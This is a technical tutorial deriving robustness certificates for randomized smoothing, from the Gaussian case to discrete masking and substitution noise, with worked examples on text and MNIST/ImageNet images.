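# Deriving robustness certificates for randomized smoothing with finite discrete noise

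## Smoothed classifiers and the Gaussian certificate

Randomized smoothing is a method for making a classifier's predictions provably stable. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, we can prove that no small change to the input would change the result, a guarantee called a robustness certificate.

Neural networks need robustness certificates because an attacker can often flip their output with a change that a person would barely notice. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, give the example "A worthwhile way to spend two hours", which a sentiment model labels positive. The same model labels it negative when "expend" replaces "spend". Many defences train the model on known attacks, and stronger attacks have broken a good number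 of them. A certificate holds against every attack within a stated limit, including attacks no one has thought of yet.

### The terms, on one sentence

Another example from Zeng and colleagues is the sentence "I really like the movie", which is to be labelled positive, negative or neutral. Suppose the noise replaces two of the five words, chosen at random, with a blank symbol □. There are ten possible copies, such as "I □ like □ movie" and "□ □ like the movie", one for each pair of hidden words. Each has probability 1/10. This list of copies and probabilities is the *noise distribution* for the sentence.

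The *base classifier* is the ordinary model that labels each copy. The *smoothed classifier* outputs the label that the base classifier gives most often over the random copies. If the base classifier labels eight of the ten copies positive, the smoothed classifier outputs "positive", and the *clean vote share* is p = 0.8 ("clean" because nobody has tampered with the sentence). One can count the votes of all ten copies, but a 50-word text with half its words hidden has about 10¹⁴ copies, so in practice one samples some of them and uses a lower confidence bound on p.

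An attacker rewrites the sentence as "I truly like this movie". The two versions differ at positions 2 and 4, so their L0 distance (for text, also the Hamming distance) is 2. Zeng and colleagues draw five masked copies of the attacked version, each showing three words, and suppose the base classifier labels three of them positive, one negative and one neutral, so the majority vote is still positive.

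That example covers one attack and five copies, but a certificate must cover every attack of a given size. The *L0 budget* r is the number of positions the attacker may change, each to any value. The *worst-case vote share*, ρ_r(p), is the lowest vote share that any base classifier with clean vote share p can have after r positions change. The *certified radius* is the largest r for which ρ_r(p) stays above one half. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition. Requiring more than half is slightly stricter than necessary when there are three or more labels, since a label can win with 40% of the vote, but it avoids bounding every rival label separately.

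An L0 budget limits only the number of positions that change. Inserting one word at the front of a sentence shifts all the others, so it counts as a change at almost every position. *CERT-ED* (2024) handles insertions and deletions by using random word deletion as the noise and a different distance.

### What the guarantee covers

The certificate guarantees that the predicted label does not change within the budget. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) distinguishes this yes-or-no guarantee from a softer one, a lower bound on the model's confidence under attack. In smoothing, we first compute the softer guarantee, the lower bound ρ_r(p) on a vote share, and then compare it with one half to determine whether the label is certified.

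Neither guarantee implies that the label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class everywhere with probability 0.75. Every input gets a certificate even though the classifier is useless. They also note that an input an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate, in which case the guarantee applies to the wrong label.

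A certificate for text can guarantee a wrong label, because the attacker may replace a word with any other. If "I really like the movie" has a certified radius of 1 with the label "positive", then the smoothed classifier must also label "I really hate the movie" positive. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that this limits the radius for harmful prompts. If removing the information in K words removes the harmful meaning, a detector that agrees with a correct judge cannot have a certified radius of K or more. A large radius on a short sentence can therefore be a sign of error. To account for correctness, experimenters report *certified accuracy*, the fraction of test inputs that the smoothed classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius.

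### The Gaussian case

The best-known certificate is for images. An image is a list of numbers x, and the noise added to each number is independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The attacker adds a fixed shift δ of Euclidean length d. Two earlier proofs, one of them from differential privacy, gave smaller radii than Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), who proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* the first guarantee for this setting that nobody can improve without knowing more about the base classifier. Derivations for discrete noise follow the same steps as their proof.

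A large neural network is too complicated to analyse directly, so Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the base classifier except its clean vote share p, the probability that it gives the winning label on noisy copies of x. Among all base classifiers with that vote share, they look for the one least likely to give the same label on noisy copies of x + δ. If even that classifier gives the label with probability above one half, the real one does too.

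To find it, compare how probable each possible copy z is under the two inputs. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability density of z under the attacked input divided by its density under the clean input. Both densities are Gaussian with the same σ, so the squared terms in z cancel and leave

ratio(z) = exp( u·d/σ² − d²/(2σ²) ),

where u is the distance from x to z measured along the direction of the shift. Moving z sideways makes no difference. The ratio equals 1 at u = d/2, halfway between the two inputs, and it rises steadily as z moves towards the attacked input and past it.

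The worst base classifier has to give the winning label to a set of copies with total clean probability p. Each unit of clean probability in that set raises the vote share under attack by the ratio of the copy it belongs to. The attacked vote share is therefore lowest when the set contains exactly the copies whose ratio is at most some threshold t.

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical hypothesis testing, and the proof is an exchange argument. Let S be the set of noisy copies whose probability under attack is at most t times their clean probability. Any other classifier with the same clean vote share loses some copies in S and gains copies outside S with the same total clean probability. Per unit of clean probability, the lost copies contributed at most t to the vote share under attack, and the gained copies contribute more than t. Its vote share under attack therefore cannot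 be lower.

Because the ratio depends only on u and increases with it, "ratio at most t" means the same as "u at most c" for some number c. Geometrically S is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Two short calculations finish the job:

- Under the clean input, u is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For S to have probability p, the boundary must lie at c = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
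- Under the attacked input, u has mean d instead. The probability of S is now Φ((c − d)/σ), which is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

The second expression is the worst-case vote share for a shift of length d. It exceeds one half exactly when d < σΦ⁻¹(p), so the certified Euclidean radius is σΦ⁻¹(p).

Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. A shift of length 0.4 can lower the vote share to Φ(1.28 − 0.8) ≈ 0.685 at worst, and one of length 0.6 can lower it to about 0.53. At length 0.7 the bound is about 0.45, which is below one half, so the certificate no longer applies. An attacker limited to a shift of length just under 0.64 could change one pixel by about 163 of 255 brightness levels, or a hundred pixels by about 16 levels each.

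The half-space classifier also shows why nobody can improve the radius from p alone. For any shift longer than σΦ⁻¹(p), there is a half-space classifier with clean vote share p whose smoothed label flips. In this sense the bound is *black-box tight*, but it can still be very pessimistic about a particular model. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed prediction is the same at every input, yet the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. This happens because p alone does not distinguish that classifier from a half-space. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the general result that two functions with the same smoothed value at x share the same worst-case bound.

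For a given p, a larger σ gives a larger certified radius, but the added noise also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and measured an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3, but ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

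The threshold of one half is also a choice. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies safety filters that flag an input as unsafe whenever the vote share exceeds a small number τ. The radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). In the numerical case above, setting τ = 0.1 doubles the radius to 1.28, but the filter then flags inputs far more readily.

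### Noise for words

Noise for text has to hide or swap words, because adding 0.3 to the word "really" does not give another word. Most work on L0 certificates uses one of three noise distributions.

*Independent masking* hides each word independently with probability β. Chen and colleagues call it the absorbing kernel. *Random subsets* keep k of the n words, chosen uniformly at random, and hide the rest, as in the ten-copy example. Both are forms of *masking noise*, or ablation. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, introduced random subsets for images, using a null symbol distinct from every real colour so that the model cannot mistake a missing pixel for a black one.

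*Uniform substitution* replaces a word with probability β, rather than hiding it. The replacement is chosen uniformly from the other items in the vocabulary, so if the vocabulary has V items, each replacement has probability β/(V − 1). Lee and colleagues applied it mainly to pixel values but noted that it works for any fixed-length sequence of tokens, giving a hand of five playing cards as an example.

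For "I really like the movie", with β = 0.4, k = 3 and a vocabulary of 10,000 words:

| Noise | One possible copy | Its probability | Number of possible copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent masking | I □ like □ movie | 0.4² × 0.6³ ≈ 0.035 | 2⁵ = 32 |
| Random subsets | I □ like □ movie | 1/10 | 10 |
| Uniform substitution | I carpet like seven movie | 0.4² × 0.6³ / 9,999² ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10,000⁵ = 10²⁰ |

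Masking helps because a copy that hides every altered position is the same whether it came from the original or the altered input. Levine and Feizi's scheme relies on hiding nearly all of the input. With 45 pixels visible in each copy of a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, any one altered pixel appears in fewer than 6% of the copies, and their smoothed classifier reached about 97% accuracy. With five pixels visible, accuracy fell to about 32%.

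### Where the Gaussian argument stops working

In the earlier example of random subsets with k = 3, the attacked sentence was "I truly like this movie". Of the ten copies of the clean sentence, only "I □ like □ movie" could also have come from the attacked one. It has probability 1/10 under both, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The other nine contain "really", "the", or both, so the attacked sentence cannot produce them and their ratio is 0.

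Nine copies therefore have the same ratio. In the Gaussian case, any single value of the ratio has probability zero, so the threshold can be set to give the accepted set a clean probability of exactly p. Here, a rule that accepts every copy up to a given ratio has a clean vote share of 0, 0.9 or 1, so it cannot match the 0.8 in the example. Delattre and colleagues give this as the reason a yes-or-no threshold generally fails for discrete noise. The worst base classifier may have to accept only part of a tied group.

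The attacked sentence also has nine copies, the ones showing "truly" or "this", that the clean sentence can never produce. The clean vote share doesn't constrain how the base classifier labels these copies, even when p = 1. Gaussian noise has no such copies because its density is positive everywhere, and the Gaussian radius grows without limit as p approaches 1.

The problem comes from the limited range of the noise and can occur with continuous inputs too. Lee and colleagues show it with noise drawn uniformly from the interval between −γ and γ. When the input is a single number and an attack shifts it by d, the noisy clean input has probability d/(2γ) of landing in a region that the noisy attacked input cannot reach. The worst-case classifier places as much of its vote p as possible in that region, which gives a certified radius of γ(2p − 1). This radius is at most γ, even when p = 1.

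Uniform substitution is more like Gaussian noise here. It can turn any starting sentence into any five-word sequence, so all the ratios are positive and finite. Chen and colleagues conclude that if p is exactly 1, the base classifier must give the winning label to every sequence, so no attack can change the vote. Many sequences still have equal ratios, because they have the same number of matches with the clean sentence and the same number with the attacked one.

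A Gaussian radius can be any positive number, but an L0 radius is a whole number of positions, so a small gain in p often doesn't change it. The Gaussian bound depends only on the length of the shift, not its direction, because the noise is the same in all directions. Likewise, masking and uniform substitution treat all positions and all words alike, so the worst-case vote share depends only on how many positions the attacker changes. With a vocabulary of 10,000, there are about a billion ways to change exactly two words of "I really like the movie", and a single calculation covers them all.

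## Finding the worst base classifier by sorting outcomes

The Gaussian argument applies to words if we let the worst base classifier accept only part of a group of copies that share a likelihood ratio. Finding the worst case is then a small optimisation problem, which sorting solves exactly.

### The worst case as a linear program

Let P(z) be the probability that the noise turns a fixed clean input into the noisy copy z, and let Q(z) be the probability that it turns a fixed attacked input into z. Let h(z) be the probability that a base classifier gives z the winning label. A deterministic classifier has h(z) equal to 0 or 1, but we also allow values in between.

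The classifier's vote share is Σ h(z)P(z) on the clean input and Σ h(z)Q(z) on the attacked one. The worst case for this attack is therefore the answer to the following problem:

minimise Σ h(z)Q(z)

subject to Σ h(z)P(z) = p and 0 ≤ h(z) ≤ 1 for every z.

Lee and colleagues define their certificate by this minimum, ρ(p). The real base classifier satisfies the constraint, so its vote share under attack cannot be below ρ(p). Allowing fractional values of h adds candidates, which can only lower the minimum, so the bound remains valid for deterministic classifiers. The bound also covers models that output a score between 0 and 1, such as the safety detectors that Chen and colleagues certify.

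Both sums are linear in h, so this is a linear program. Standard solvers exist for such problems, but this one is hard to solve because it has one unknown for every possible copy, which means 10²⁰ unknowns for a five-word sentence under uniform substitution.

### Pooling copies with the same ratio

A *constant-ratio region* is a set of copies with the same likelihood ratio c, so Q(z) = c·P(z) for every copy z in the region. If these copies contribute s to the clean vote share, they contribute c·s to the vote share under attack, however the classifier distributes its votes among them. We can therefore replace the values of h in the region with their average, weighted by clean probability, without changing either vote share, which leaves one unknown per region.

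Copies that the clean input cannot produce have an infinite ratio. They do not affect the constraint, so the worst classifier never gives them the winning label. Copies that neither input can produce are left out of the calculation.

In the earlier example of random subsets, the copies of "I really like the movie" and its attacked version form three regions, with nine copies at ratio 0, one at ratio 1 and nine at an infinite ratio. The worst classifier can reach its clean vote share of 0.8 by accepting only copies with ratio 0, which leaves it a vote share of 0 under attack. It can accept eight of these nine copies, or accept each of the nine with probability 8/9.

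For each region i, let a_i be its total clean probability, b_i its total attacked probability, c_i = b_i/a_i the ratio of the two, and g_i the fraction of the region that the classifier accepts. The problem is now to minimise Σ g_i b_i subject to Σ g_i a_i = p, with every g_i between 0 and 1. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) point out in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* that the computation needed for a certificate depends on how many regions there are and how hard it is to compute their probabilities. Both depend on the noise, but the method below is the same for any finite discrete noise.

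### Filling from the lowest ratio upwards

As in the Gaussian case, the worst classifier accepts copies region by region, in increasing order of their ratio, until the accepted copies have total clean probability p.

Take four regions, A to D, and a clean vote share of 0.7:

| Region | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Ratio | Fraction accepted | Vote under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
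| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

Region A supplies 0.5 of the clean vote. The remaining 0.2 comes from B, whose clean probability is 0.3, so the classifier accepts two thirds of B. The worst-case vote share is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

Exchanging outcomes shows why no other choice does better. A classifier that accepts 40% of A and all of B and C also has a clean vote share of 0.7, but its vote share under attack is 0.04 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.74. Moving 0.2 of clean probability from C to A keeps the clean vote share the same and lowers the attacked vote share by 0.2 × (2 − 0.2) = 0.36, to 0.38. Moving another 0.1 from B to A lowers it by 0.08, to 0.3. The classifier now accepts all of A and none of C, so no further exchange can lower the attacked vote share.

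Chen and colleagues prove the general result with this kind of exchange. If a classifier accepts part of one region while a region with a lower ratio is not fully accepted, moving a little clean probability from the first region to the second reduces the attacked vote share, so the original classifier was not the worst.

We can also compare the sorted solution directly with any rival, as Lee and colleagues do. Order the regions so that c_1 < c_2 < …, and let m be the region where the running total of clean probability reaches p. The sorted solution g* accepts everything before m, part or all of m, and nothing after it. For any other choice g with the same clean vote share,

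Σ (g_i − g*_i) b_i = Σ c_i (g_i − g*_i) a_i ≥ c_m Σ (g_i − g*_i) a_i = 0.

The inequality holds term by term. Before region m, g_i cannot exceed g*_i = 1, so the term is zero or negative, and replacing c_i by the larger c_m can only lower it. After region m, the term is zero or positive, and replacing c_i by the smaller c_m can only lower it. The last sum is zero because both choices have clean vote share p. These sums exclude any region with infinite ratio, but accepting any of such a region would only add to the attacked vote.

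The resulting formula is

ρ(p) = b_1 + … + b_{m−1} + c_m (p − a_1 − … − a_{m−1}).

The first terms are for the regions accepted in full, and the last term is for the part of region m needed to reach p. In the example, the sum is 0.1 + 1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.3.

Lee and colleagues, like Bojchevski and colleagues, define the ratio as clean probability divided by attacked probability, the inverse of the ratio here. They therefore sort from highest to lowest and divide by the last region's ratio where we multiply by it. In their convention, region A has ratio 5 and region D has ratio 0. Chen and colleagues use the same ratio as here and call it the trading rate. Mixing the two conventions reverses the order and can produce an invalid bound. In the example, the reversed order accepts D, C, B and then part of A, and gives a "bound" of 0.94. A true bound cannot exceed p, because a classifier that gives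 every copy the winning label with probability p has vote share p on every input.

### The same problem as packing and as testing

Chen and colleagues describe the calculation as a fractional knapsack problem, in which one packs a bag with items that can be cut to any size. Each copy is an item with weight P(z) and value Q(z). The usual aim is to maximize the total value without exceeding the bag's capacity, but here the aim is to minimize it while packing a total weight of exactly p. Taking items in order of value per unit of weight solves both versions, and only the last item needs cutting. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses a similar knapsack argument for noise that deletes words.

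This is a hypothesis-testing problem. A detector receives one noisy copy and classifies it as coming from either the clean input or the attacked one. If it answers "attacked" with probability 1 − h(z), its false-alarm rate on clean copies is 1 − p, and its detection rate on attacked copies is 1 minus the attacked vote share. The worst base classifier therefore corresponds to the detector with the highest detection rate at that false-alarm rate. In the example, a detector with a 30% false-alarm rate can catch at most 70% of attacked copies. Noise that makes the two inputs harder to tell apart lowers this maximum and so raises the bound.

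The partial region also has a precedent in statistics. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) states the continuous Neyman–Pearson lemma with an explicit condition that rules out tied groups of copies. K. D. Tocher extended the theory to discontinuous variables in 1950, and *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) cites his proof for the discrete bound.

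### The shape of the bound

In the example, the graph of ρ(p) against p starts at (0, 0) and rises with slope 0.2 to (0.5, 0.1) as the classifier fills region A. It then rises with slope 1 to (0.8, 0.4) as the classifier fills B, and with slope 2 to (1, 0.8) as it fills C. Each slope is the ratio of the region being filled. The regions are in increasing order of ratio, so the curve only gets steeper.

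The height at the right-hand end, ρ(1), is 0.8 rather than 1 because a copy of the attacked input falls in region D with probability 0.2. In general, ρ(1) is 1 minus the probability that the attacked input produces a copy that the clean input cannot produce. For the five-word sentence with two hidden words and two changed ones, ρ(1) is 0.1, so no vote share is high enough for a certificate.

The curve in the example reaches 0.5 at p = 0.85. We can check this from the regions. A and B together use 0.8 of clean probability and give an attacked vote share of 0.4, and the remaining 0.1 of vote share takes another 0.05 of clean probability from C. For a filter with a decision threshold of 0.1, p > 0.5 is enough.

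The slope also determines how much an error in p changes the bound. In this example, underestimating p by 0.01 lowers the bound by 0.02 near p = 1, but by only 0.002 below p = 0.5.

Continuous noise can produce straight segments too. Chen and colleagues apply the same sorting to Laplace noise, whose density at distance u is proportional to e^(−|u|/b). If the attacker shifts a single number by d, every copy beyond the attacked value has the same ratio, e^(d/b). When p is close enough to 1, the bound is the straight line 1 − (1 − p)e^(d/b).

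The curve never falls as p rises, because its slopes are ratios of probabilities and so cannot be negative. Chen and colleagues also prove this without using the regions. They take the worst classifier for vote share p and multiply all its values by q/p, where q is smaller than p. This gives a valid classifier with clean vote share q, and its attacked vote share shrinks by the same factor. The worst case at q is at least as low as this reduced share, so it cannot be higher than the worst case at p. We can therefore use a lower confidence bound in place of the unknown p. If the true vote share is higher than the bound, the certificate is merely more cautious than necessary.

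### From one attack to every attack

So far the attacked input has been fixed, but a certificate has to hold for every input within the L0 budget. By symmetry, one calculation covers all inputs with the same number of changed positions.

Suppose one attack changes "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie", and another changes it to "You really adore the movie". Under uniform substitution, we can turn the first problem into the second by relabelling. We swap positions 1 and 2, swap positions 3 and 4, and rename the words so that "really" in position 2 becomes "I" in position 1 and "truly" becomes "You". Likewise, "the" in position 4 becomes "like" in position 3, and "this" becomes "adore". The remaining words can be matched in any one-to-one way that keeps the clean sentence fixed.

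A copy's probability depends only on which of its positions agree with the input, and the relabelling preserves agreement with both the clean and the attacked sentence. Each copy therefore has the same clean and attacked probabilities after relabelling, so the two attacks have the same regions with the same totals. Lee and colleagues use this symmetry to replace every attack on r positions with one standard pair of inputs, which gives a single curve, ρ_r(p), for each r. Masking noise has the same symmetry, except that the relabelling must leave the blank symbol unchanged.

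The two attacks have the same worst case only because we minimise over all base classifiers, and for every classifier vulnerable to one attack, a relabelled classifier is equally vulnerable to the other. A particular classifier may lack this symmetry. For example, a real sentiment classifier may be far more sensitive to a change in "like" than to a change in "the".

Bojchevski and colleagues use less symmetric noise on lists of ones and zeros, such as the presence or absence of links in a network. The noise flips ones and zeros with different probabilities. Their bound depends on how many of each the attacker flips, so a budget of r flips requires a separate check for each way of dividing r between ones and zeros.

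An attacker who may change up to r positions can also carry out any attack allowed under a smaller budget. Delattre and colleagues use this fact to show that the bound over all attacks within a budget cannot rise as the budget grows. To compute only one curve per budget, we also need to know that changing exactly r positions is at least as damaging as changing fewer.

We can prove this for masking and uniform substitution by constructing a classifier. Let the smaller attack be "I truly like the movie" and the larger one "I truly like this movie". Take the worst base classifier against the smaller attack and add a step before it that restores position 4. With masking noise, the step writes "the" in that position whenever it is visible. With uniform substitution, the step discards the existing word and draws a fresh noisy version of "the". This leaves the distribution of noisy copies of the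 clean sentence unchanged and turns noisy copies of the larger attack into noisy copies of the smaller one. The combined classifier therefore has the same clean vote share as the original and does as badly against two changes as the original did against one. So ρ_2(p) cannot exceed ρ_1(p), and the same argument works for any r.

For each r, the threshold ρ_r⁻¹(0.5) is the clean vote share at which the curve reaches one half. Lee and colleagues find it by going through the sorted regions and adding up attacked probability until the total is 0.5. The clean probability accumulated by then is the threshold. An input's certified radius is the largest r for which its clean vote share exceeds the threshold.

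The thresholds depend on the noise and the size of the input, but not on the model or the particular input, so one table works for every model and every input of the same size under the same noise. In Lee and colleagues' implementation, each entry took about four days to compute for full-size ImageNet photographs and less than a second for small images of handwritten digits. Once the table is computed and p is known, certifying an input at a given radius takes a single comparison.

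### Why p alone cannot give a better bound

The Gaussian bound is black-box tight because the half-space classifier reaches it. The bound for discrete noise is also black-box tight, because the sorted solution is a function that reaches it.

In the example, the function gives the winning label to every copy in A, gives it to copies in B with probability 2/3, and never gives it to copies in C or D. Its clean vote share is 0.7 and its attacked vote share is 0.3. No method can guarantee an attacked vote share above 0.3 for every base classifier with p = 0.7, because this function is one of those classifiers. The same argument works for any noise distribution and any p. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* notes that smoothing can certify any classifier without modifying it because the guarantee depends on the classifier only through p.

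The proof allows the base classifier to answer at random. If each region in the example were a single copy, a deterministic classifier could reach p = 0.7 only by accepting A and C, and its vote share under attack would be at least 0.5, above the bound of 0.3. Chen and colleagues treat this restricted case as a 0–1 knapsack problem, in which items cannot be split. When a region contains many copies of small probability, a deterministic classifier can accept a subset with almost exactly the required total, so the restriction makes little difference.

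### More than two labels

Even with three or more labels, ρ_r(p) > 1/2 is the best test we can get from p alone, because the remaining votes might all go to one other label. To get a better test, we have to know how those votes are divided.

Suppose a rival label has clean vote share q. The copies that do *not* receive that label have clean vote share 1 − q, and we can apply the lower bound to them as if they formed a label of their own. Their share under attack is at least ρ(1 − q), so the rival's is at most 1 − ρ(1 − q). *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) states the bounds in this form. If the winner has clean vote share p, its label is safe when

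ρ(p) > 1 − ρ(1 − q).

The upper bound increases with q, so checking the runner-up label is enough. With two labels, q = 1 − p and the condition reduces to ρ(p) > 1/2.

The upper bound also has a greedy solution. Bojchevski and colleagues assign regions to the winner from one end of the sorted list and to the runner-up from the other. The runner-up starts with the region of infinite ratio, which had no effect in the two-label calculation but matters here because it adds to the runner-up's vote under attack without using any of its clean vote.

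Suppose the winner in the four-region example has 80% of the clean vote and no other label has more than 5%. The winner's worst case is ρ(0.8) = 0.4, so the two-label test fails. The runner-up does best under attack if it gets all of D, which contributes 0.2, and if its 0.05 of clean vote lies in C, which contributes another 0.1. Its vote share under attack is therefore at most 0.3, which is less than the winner's 0.4, so the prediction is still certified.

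A single base classifier can reach both extremes at once, because the two labels fill from opposite ends of the sorted list and their clean shares sum to at most 1. Therefore, no condition based only on p and q can improve on this one.

To estimate both vote shares from samples, Bojchevski and colleagues compute a confidence interval for every label and divide the permitted error probability by the number of labels, so that all the intervals hold simultaneously. This widens each interval and slightly lowers the lower bound on p. They found the multi-label certificate better in most of their experiments, though the simpler test can sometimes certify a larger radius. Scholten and colleagues used the multi-label version for graphs, with seven classes, and the simpler test for images.

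## Certificates for masking and random subsets

Each masked copy either hides every position the attacker altered or shows at least one. There are therefore only three regions of constant likelihood ratio, and the worst-case vote share has a one-line formula.

### Three regions

With random subsets, there are C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to choose the k visible positions, so each copy of the clean input has probability 1/C(n, k). The same is true of each copy of the attacked input, which differs from the clean one at r positions. Together the copies form three regions:

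- *Clean-only* copies show at least one altered position with its original word. The attacked input cannot produce them, so their likelihood ratio is 0.
- *Shared* copies hide all r altered positions. Both inputs produce them with the same probability, so their ratio is 1.
- *Attacked-only* copies show at least one of the attacker's words. The clean input cannot produce them, so their ratio is infinite.

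Let Δ be the probability that a random copy of the clean input is clean-only. The probability that the copy is shared, called the overlap probability, is 1 − Δ.

The worst base classifier fills the clean-only region first, because votes there disappear under attack. If p is at most Δ, all its votes fit in that region and the attacked vote share is 0. Otherwise the remaining p − Δ has to come from shared copies, which are worth as much after the attack as before it. Therefore

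ρ_r(p) = max(0, p − Δ),

and a prediction is certified against r changes when p > 1/2 + Δ.

### Counting the shared copies

A copy is shared when all k visible positions come from the n − r that the attacker left alone. There are C(n − r, k) ways to choose them, so

Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k).

This count follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. The probability that exactly j altered positions are among the k visible ones is C(r, j)·C(n − r, k − j)/C(n, k), and the overlap probability is the case j = 0. With 20 words, five visible and two altered, a copy shows none of the altered words with probability 0.553, one with probability 0.395 and both with probability 0.053. The bound treats the last two cases alike because the worst base classifier may change its output when just one altered word is visible.

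For long inputs the factorials become enormous, so it is easier to take the altered positions one at a time. The noise hides the first with probability (n − k)/n and, given that, the second with probability (n − k − 1)/(n − 1). Multiplying r such factors gives the probability that all r altered positions are hidden. In the example, this is 15/20 × 14/19 = 0.553, as before.

For n = 20 and k = 5 there are 15,504 copies:

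| Altered words r | Shared copies | Δ | p must exceed | ρ_r(0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11,628 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 8,568 | 0.447 | 0.947 | 0.453 |
| 3 | 6,188 | 0.601 | 1.101 | 0.299 |

A vote share of 0.9 gives a certified radius of 1. A radius of 3 would require a vote share above 1.101, which is impossible because the share cannot exceed 1, even if the base classifier gives all 15,504 copies the same label.

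### Hiding each position independently

Under independent masking, copies no longer have equal probabilities. A copy with h hidden positions has probability β^h(1 − β)^(n−h). But a shared copy has the same h whichever input it came from, so its ratio is still 1, and the three regions and the formula for ρ_r(p) carry over. The noise hides all r altered positions with probability β^r, which gives

Δ = 1 − β^r.

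Δ does not depend on the length of the input. Since p − Δ exceeds 1/2 when β^r > 3/2 − p, the certified radius is the largest whole number r below log(3/2 − p)/log β.

Setting β = 0.75 hides the same fraction of a 20-word text, on average, as keeping exactly five words. The values of Δ for one, two and three altered words are 0.25, 0.438 and 0.578. From two altered words onwards, they are slightly lower than when exactly five words are kept. When exactly 15 words are hidden, hiding one altered word leaves only 14 hidden places for the other 19 words, so a second altered word is a little more likely to be visible than under independent masking, where hiding one word doesn't affect the others. The difference shrinks as texts get longer. With three altered words in a 200-word text, the overlap probability is 0.420 when exactly 50 words are kept and 0.422 under independent masking.

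Independent masking lowers p in a way that Δ does not reflect, because the number of visible words varies. At β = 0.75, about 9% of the copies of a 20-word text have two or fewer visible words, and the base classifier will often get those wrong.

### The ceiling on the radius

At p = 1 the worst-case vote share is 1 − Δ, the overlap probability, so a majority-vote certificate is impossible once at least half of the copies show an altered position, however good the base classifier is. Each factor in the product above is at most 1 − k/n, so the overlap probability is at most (1 − k/n)^r, which is at most e^(−rk/n). The overlap probability can therefore exceed one half only if r < 0.69·n/k. A scheme that shows half the words can certify at most one change, and one that shows a tenth of them can certify at most six.

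Levine and Feizi varied k on MNIST, the standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They measured accuracy and the median certified radius, ranking misclassified images below those with radius 0. The ceilings below follow from the formula for Δ.

| Visible pixels k | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32.3% | none | 101 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
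| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

With k = 5 visible pixels, the formula allows a radius of up to 101, but the classifier gets most of the images wrong. With k = 100, the classifier is nearly always right, but the maximum radius is 5. The highest median radius is 8, at k = 40 and k = 45. At k = 45, radius 8 requires p > 0.878 and radius 9 requires p > 0.914, so p for the typical digit lies between those two values.

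The certificate guarantees robustness to far fewer pixel changes than practical attacks need to succeed. Levine and Feizi ran an existing attack on 275 digits, and it had to change a median of 31 pixels to make the k = 45 classifier err or abstain, compared with nine for an unprotected network.

On ImageNet, the ceiling mostly determines the radii. Levine and Feizi kept 500, 1,000 or 2,000 of 50,176 pixels, and the median radii among correctly classified images were 63, 33 and 16, compared with ceilings of 69, 34 and 17. A better base classifier would get more images right, but it could only slightly raise the radius of a typical image that the current one already gets right.

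Lowering the decision threshold raises the largest radius that can be certified. Chen and colleagues certify safety detectors that flag a prompt as harmful when its vote share reaches τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Under independent masking, their radius is log(1 − p + τ)/log β, rounded down. The radius is largest at p = 1, where it is 4 for β = 0.1 and 7 for β = 0.25. With a threshold of one half, they could not certify any changes at β = 0.1.

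The effect appears in their test on longer prompts, which they made by repeating each harmful request. For a detector built on the language model Llama-3-8B, with β = 0.1, the average radius was 1.82 for the original requests and 3.70 for requests written twice. It levelled off at 3.94 for three repetitions and 3.88 for five, just under the ceiling of 4. With β = 0.25, the average radius kept rising, reaching 6.84 at five repetitions.

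Raising the radius this way becomes meaningless at the extreme. In another test, Chen and colleagues left the first ten tokens (words or word pieces) of the prompt unmasked and applied the noise to the rest. The average radius grew from 3.87 at β = 0.1 to 12.35 at β = 0.5, and was infinite at β = 1. The detector then receives only the first ten tokens, so nothing the attacker writes after them can change its output, even if it changes the request.

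### Two proofs of the same bound

Levine and Feizi proved the bound for random subsets without using likelihood ratios. They split a label's vote share into the votes from copies that hide every altered position and the votes from copies that show at least one. The first part is the same for both inputs because the copies are the same. The second part lies between 0 and Δ for each input, so the two vote shares differ by at most Δ.

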